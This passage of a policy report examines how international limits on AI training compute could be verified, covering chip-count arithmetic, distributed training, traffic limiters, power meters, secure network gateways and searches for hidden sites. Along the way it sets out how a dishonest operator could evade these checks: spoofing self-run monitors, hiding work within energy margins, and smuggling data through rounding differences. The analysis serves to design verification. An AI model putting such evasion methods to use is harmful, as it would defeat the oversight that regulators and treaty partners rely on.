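The site that trains the model also has to send the others its updated parameters. At two bytes each, the 671-billion-parameter model's parameters take up 1.34 terabytes, the same as the gradients, and take about 36 minutes to send at 5 Gbit/s. The other sites can keep working with the old version until the new one arrives, although their attempts become less useful if the version is too old. Compression or a faster link would shorten the delay.

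Rahman considers reinforcement learning easier to spread across sites than pretraining, and simulated only pretraining because it is the harder case. Reinforcement learning still requires a pretrained model, but a developer who starts with a published one can skip pretraining, the stage that needs the most communication.

Suppose the firm uses its 10,000 chips for reinforcement learning and 80 per cent of the computing goes into producing text. Only 2,000 chips then need the fast links required for ordinary training. The other 8,000 could be spread over many small sites that look to an outsider as though they are answering customers' questions. A verifier that dismissed those sites as too poorly connected for training would miss four-fifths of the computing in the run.

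## What verifying training-scale compute requires

A legal limit on training is usually a number of operations, but a co-location check counts chips, so a verifier has to work out how many chips could reach the limit and how long they would take.

### From a number of operations to chips and days

The number of operations in a training run is

*C* = *N* × *R* × *u* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *R* is the peak rate of one chip, *u* is the share of that peak the chips achieve, and *T* is the running time. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that peak, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days.

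The next table repeats the calculation for an older and a newer chip, again at 40 per cent of each chip's peak. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the A100's peak. The Blackwell row assumes a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| Chip | Peak operations per second (16-bit) | Chip-days for 10²⁶ operations | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Time on 10,000 chips |
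|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 9.3 million | 93,000 | 2.5 years |
| H100 | 10¹⁵ | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 289 days |
| Blackwell | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 million | 12,000 | 116 days |

Two generations of chip improvements cut the number of chips needed for training-scale compute by a factor of eight. A rule that exempts sites below a fixed number of chips therefore gets weaker with every generation, unless legislators keep lowering that number.

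The number format matters here, as it did for the order's threshold for clusters. The order counted operations on 8-bit integers and 32-bit numbers alike, but an A100 can do 32 times as many per second on 8-bit integers as its general-purpose circuits can on 32-bit numbers.

A lower threshold changes the problem more than a new chip does. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, which takes 29,000 H100-days. The firm's 10,000 chips could do that in less than three days, and 290 chips could do it in 100 days.

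A co-location check measures the number of chips, *N*. If it also identifies the chips, the verifier can look up their peak speed, *R*. It does not measure their utilisation, *u*, or how long they run, *T*, so it sets only an upper limit on the computing. At 40 per cent of their peak, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, but the check would give the same result whether they trained a model, answered customers' questions or were idle all year.

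### Five things a count leaves open

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into confirming that AI chips are used as declared and within the rules, that the declarations cover everything done in known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A co-location check helps mainly with known data centres, and even there it leaves gaps. The table lists what else a verifier needs.

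| Requirement | What could go wrong without it | Main ways to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete chip inventory | The prover lists only some of its chips | A register that follows each chip from the factory |
| Continuity between checks | Chips leave after one check and return before the next | Cameras, seals, guarded doors and unannounced checks |
| Known links out of the site | Other sites join the same training run | Inspection of cables, and limits on traffic |
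| An account of what the chips computed | Chips declared for customer service train a model | Recorded traffic, repeated computations and power readings |
| No undeclared sites | The run takes place somewhere else | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |

How continuously the verifier must monitor depends on the compute limit. The firm would need most of a year to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations, so an inspector who comes every month would visit about nine times during the run. If the limit is 10²⁴, the firm could finish ten runs of that size between two monthly visits, and only continuous monitoring would help.

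Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification that could meet these needs:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

The paper argues that a full version of any one layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that states should combine several. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation and could provide some assurance soon. The three technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress on a long list of problems. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed.

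In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they consider workable would need special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could examine confidential data without revealing it.

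They deliberately assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, so their plan has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. This is sensible for a treaty that takes years to negotiate, but it greatly increases the number of buildings that need the hardware. Their five years would start only once the effort begins, so the figure is not a forecast.

### Searching for undeclared sites

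The size of a hidden site depends on the compute threshold. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a state would need 29,000 H100s, which draw about 41 megawatts with cooling. A building like that needs a large grid connection, many deliveries and a sizeable staff. A run of 10²⁴ operations over the same period needs 290 H100s and about 0.4 megawatts. With Blackwell chips, the smaller run would take fewer than two racks, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

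Checks at declared sites cannot find either one. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic-recording scheme does not cover undeclared chips. A chip register limits how many chips could be missing, but it needs to be very accurate. If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is right and those chips match the H100, 6 per cent of them would be enough for the larger run.

The search therefore depends on people reporting the site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If, for illustration, each person at a hidden site had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 64 per cent with 50 people and 10 per cent with five. A state would choose loyal staff, so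 the real chances may be lower.

Interviews can reveal a hidden project if staff contradict one another, though this depends on how well they lie. Intelligence agencies can look for sites without the other state's permission, but other governments may be unable to check the agencies' findings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because the images are less robust.

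A state may also refuse to let inspectors into a suspected site. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation, or presume that the state is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The state would then face consequences for refusing even if nobody could prove what is in the building.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

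At a declared site, a verifier could limit how much data groups of chips can exchange with each other, so that the groups can answer users' questions but not train a large model together. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to "Fixed Set", a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a small set of closely networked chips that nobody can easily connect to other chips. The groups of 128 chips mentioned earlier are one version of it.

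Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test of such limits in July 2026. They used two servers on Microsoft's cloud service, each with two A100 chips, joined by a 100 Gbit/s link. A small program on each server counted the data going in and out and sent the totals to a database every 15 seconds. The database raised an alarm if the traffic exceeded a threshold.

They ran two ordinary training jobs, on language models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters. They also used finished models to produce text, images and five-second videos. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model with a basic version of DiLoCo, the low-communication method, in which the servers exchanged updates only every 500 steps.

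| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Almost none, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s |
| Producing images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Producing text | About 0.01 MB/s on average |

The proposed limit, based on these results, is 1 MB/s. Ordinary training used at least 2,000 times that rate, while generating text used about a hundredth of it. Generating images came close enough to the limit that a busier service might exceed it, so the verifier may have to adjust the limit to the site's workload.

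The low-communication run reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alarm. A limit that physically blocked faster traffic would have been more effective than an alarm. With a limit of 1 MB/s, 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours to send. The ordinary run sent its 10 terabytes in roughly 80 minutes, so if the low-communication run took about as long, the limit would have made it take about 20 times longer.

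More advanced methods would narrow this gap. If the 671-billion-parameter model from the previous section were trained with 10-second steps, an exchange every 500 steps and the same compression as Covenant-72B, each group would have to send an average of about 3.7 MB/s, which is only four times the proposed limit. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about a hundredth of that, well below the limit. Nobody has shown how good a large model trained with these settings would be. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that better methods may allow training below the limit, and they leave reinforcement learning for later research.

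The larger weakness is that the monitoring program ran on the prover's servers, under the prover's control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also watched only the main network card and the connections inside each server, so it would have missed traffic on a second network. The test shows that training and answering questions produce very different traffic, at least on four chips, but not that a verifier could measure that traffic at a site run by a dishonest prover.

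A limiter in separate hardware would be harder to fool. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that uses a network card with its own processor to limit the traffic of a tray of chips. The verifier would still have to inspect the cables to check that every link passed through a limiter.

Honest sites would also need exceptions to the 1 MB/s limit, because loading a 1.34-terabyte model onto the chips at that rate would take more than two weeks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending each model through a server that the verifier trusts. Loading is easy to recognise in principle because the data flows only one way, whereas groups that train together have to both send and receive data.

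### How much computing a power meter can rule out

A power meter can sit outside the prover's equipment, which avoids the problem of untrusted monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues studied how much extra computing a prover could run without making the total energy look suspicious, assuming that the meter is perfect and the declared work took place.

The energy used per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies and the voltage, all of which the prover controls. If the declared work uses less energy than it plausibly could have, the prover could have used the difference for something else. The prover also controls fans and idle equipment, whose energy use the verifier knows only approximately.

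Kimpson and colleagues express the largest amount of hidden work as a fraction *β* of all the work the machine could do in the declared number format. Two limits apply, and *β* is the smaller of them:

- Energy: (*h* × (*a* − *b*) + *d*) / *c*
- Capacity: *γ* × (1 − *h*)

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, *a* and *b* are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and *c* is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term *d* is the uncertainty about fans and other overheads, divided by the machine's capacity. The capacity limit exists because hidden work has to fit into the remaining time, and *γ* is how much faster the chip runs in the hidden format. Because 8-bit work on an A100 runs twice as fast as 16-bit work, *β* can be greater than 1.

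The worst case measured on A100 chips was *β* = 1.16, so the meter rules out almost nothing. This figure combines the values most favourable to the cheat, which a real schedule may not be able to achieve together. A schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least *β* = 0.41. With the strictest extra conditions, such as letting the verifier repeat the declared work at known chip settings, *β* fell to 0.059.

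These fractions are large enough to exceed a training limit. The firm's 10,000 H100s could theoretically perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If the A100 results carried over to them, a fraction of 0.41 would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the executive order's threshold. Even 0.059 would be 1.9 × 10²⁵, or 19 times the draft treaty's limit. A meter is therefore useful for confirming that a site is too small or mostly idle, but verifying a busy site requires a more detailed account of its work.

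### Recording traffic and recomputing samples

The data entering and leaving the site could give a more detailed account. Cankaya and colleagues would put a gateway device on every line between the cluster and the outside world. The gateway removes places where the prover could hide messages, for example by overwriting spare fields and releasing data on a fixed schedule. It sends the verifier only fingerprints of the data, and an optical splitter gives the prover a copy of what is sent, so the prover can confirm that no secrets leave with the fingerprints. The verifier later picks a fingerprint at random, and a secure facility repeats the declared computation using the prover's stored data and checks that the output has the same fingerprint.

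A prover who secretly trains a model has to get the result out of the building. If it leaves through the gateway, the outgoing data will not match any declared computation, and a random check may reveal the mismatch. Repeated checks also show that the declared work used the chips' time, which leaves less time for undeclared work.

Sampling limits the work of verification because the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the site. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, if 3,000 sampled records all pass, a verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of all the records are false.

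Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed to keep a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips that answer questions at full capacity. The chips produce 200 million tokens a second, and each token is sent out as about 200 bytes of data. The year's traffic comes to 1,260 petabytes, which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives. The researchers put this at less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre and think better data management could cut the storage cost substantially. A site with 10,000 chips would need about a tenth as much storage.

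The gateway would be cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calculates that a site with 200,000 chips sends out about 600 Gbit/s when answering questions. The parts for a gateway that could handle 100 times as much traffic would cost about $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for a data centre of that size. The estimate excludes installation and security. Cankaya also notes that researchers still need to measure the traffic that real AI data centres produce.

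The most serious gap is that repeated computations do not always give identical results. Chips add numbers in different orders, which produces small rounding differences and occasionally a different word. A checker that tolerates these differences will also let through messages hidden in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 busy chips, that is 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The firm's 10,000 chips would need about 46 days.

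In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, the verifier measures this leak by checking how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of output. In information theory, an output that the computation predicted with probability *p* contains −log₂ *p* bits of unexplained information. An output predicted with certainty contains none, one predicted with 93 per cent probability contains about 0.1 bits, and one predicted with 50 per cent probability contains one bit. The sum over all the outputs is an upper bound on how much information the prover could have smuggled out.

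The paper proposes three ways to repeat the computation without exposing secrets. The prover could do it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, or the verifier could do it inside an enclosure the prover controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Such proofs are still slow. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites one that took an A100 more than 13 minutes for a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

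Another remedy is to make repeated computations match exactly. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work that does this for some models and settings, provided the operator records details such as how many requests the chips processed together. If this method works at full scale, it could almost eliminate the leak.

No complete system exists yet. Cankaya and colleagues have a software simulation that handles about 39 Mbit/s, far below the 100 Gbit/s of a typical data-centre line. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 Gbit/s, but those are designed for settings where everyone trusts the device's owner. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups have prototyped physical network taps. The paper on unexplained information only outlines a plan for a prototype. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers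 for a few months, which suggests that lack of funding and staff is a bigger obstacle than the price of parts.

Recorded traffic also gives verifiers less information about training than about answering questions. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that the monitored boundary could enclose just a few hundred chips for answering questions, but would have to enclose up to the entire cluster for training unless the verifier tapped the very fast links inside. Cankaya estimates that taps on the optical links between chips would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent as much as the data centre. Copper links within a rack are harder to tap, and some of Google's clusters join more than 9,000 chips before any traffic reaches the outer network. A whole training run could take place inside such a group without its traffic reaching a tap on the outer network.

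### What co-location adds

These schemes all need a boundary, which is easier to guard when the chips are co-located. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody physically monitors the building, because one unrecorded cable or radio link would defeat the gateway. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for continuous monitoring of the people who enter, the equipment they touch, the cables to the taps, radio and sound signals, and the outer perimeter. If the firm's 10,000 chips are in one building, the verifier has to arrange this monitoring only once, instead of forty times for chips spread across forty buildings.

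The verifier would also have fewer links to watch. By Cankaya's method, 10,000 chips used to answer questions send out about 30 Gbit/s, which fits on a single 100 Gbit/s line. Inside the building, the chips' network ports can carry up to 4,000 Tbit/s in total. If the firm split an ordinary training run between two buildings, part of that internal traffic would have to pass between them. For the 671-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps, this traffic would average about 1.07 Tbit/s in each direction, roughly 36 times the traffic from answering questions.

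Co-location also makes inspections cheaper. An inspector who checks 29 randomly chosen servers, as in the earlier example, needs only one visit if all the servers are in one building, but would have to visit about 21 buildings if the firm had spread them evenly over forty.

If everything is behind one gateway, a fault there could cut off the entire site. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips earns about $100,000 a day from answering questions, so the operator could lose almost $4 million a day during an outage. It would therefore want spare gateway devices, which the verifier would also have to inspect.

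Large training runs no longer strictly need a single site, so a verifier cannot rely on developers to keep their chips together. An agreement could require them to do so, and consolidating most AI chips is feasible according to the draft treaty's commentary. Moving 1,000 chips to an unapproved building would then be a violation in itself. The verifier would need to prove only that the chips had moved, which is much easier than proving what they had computed.
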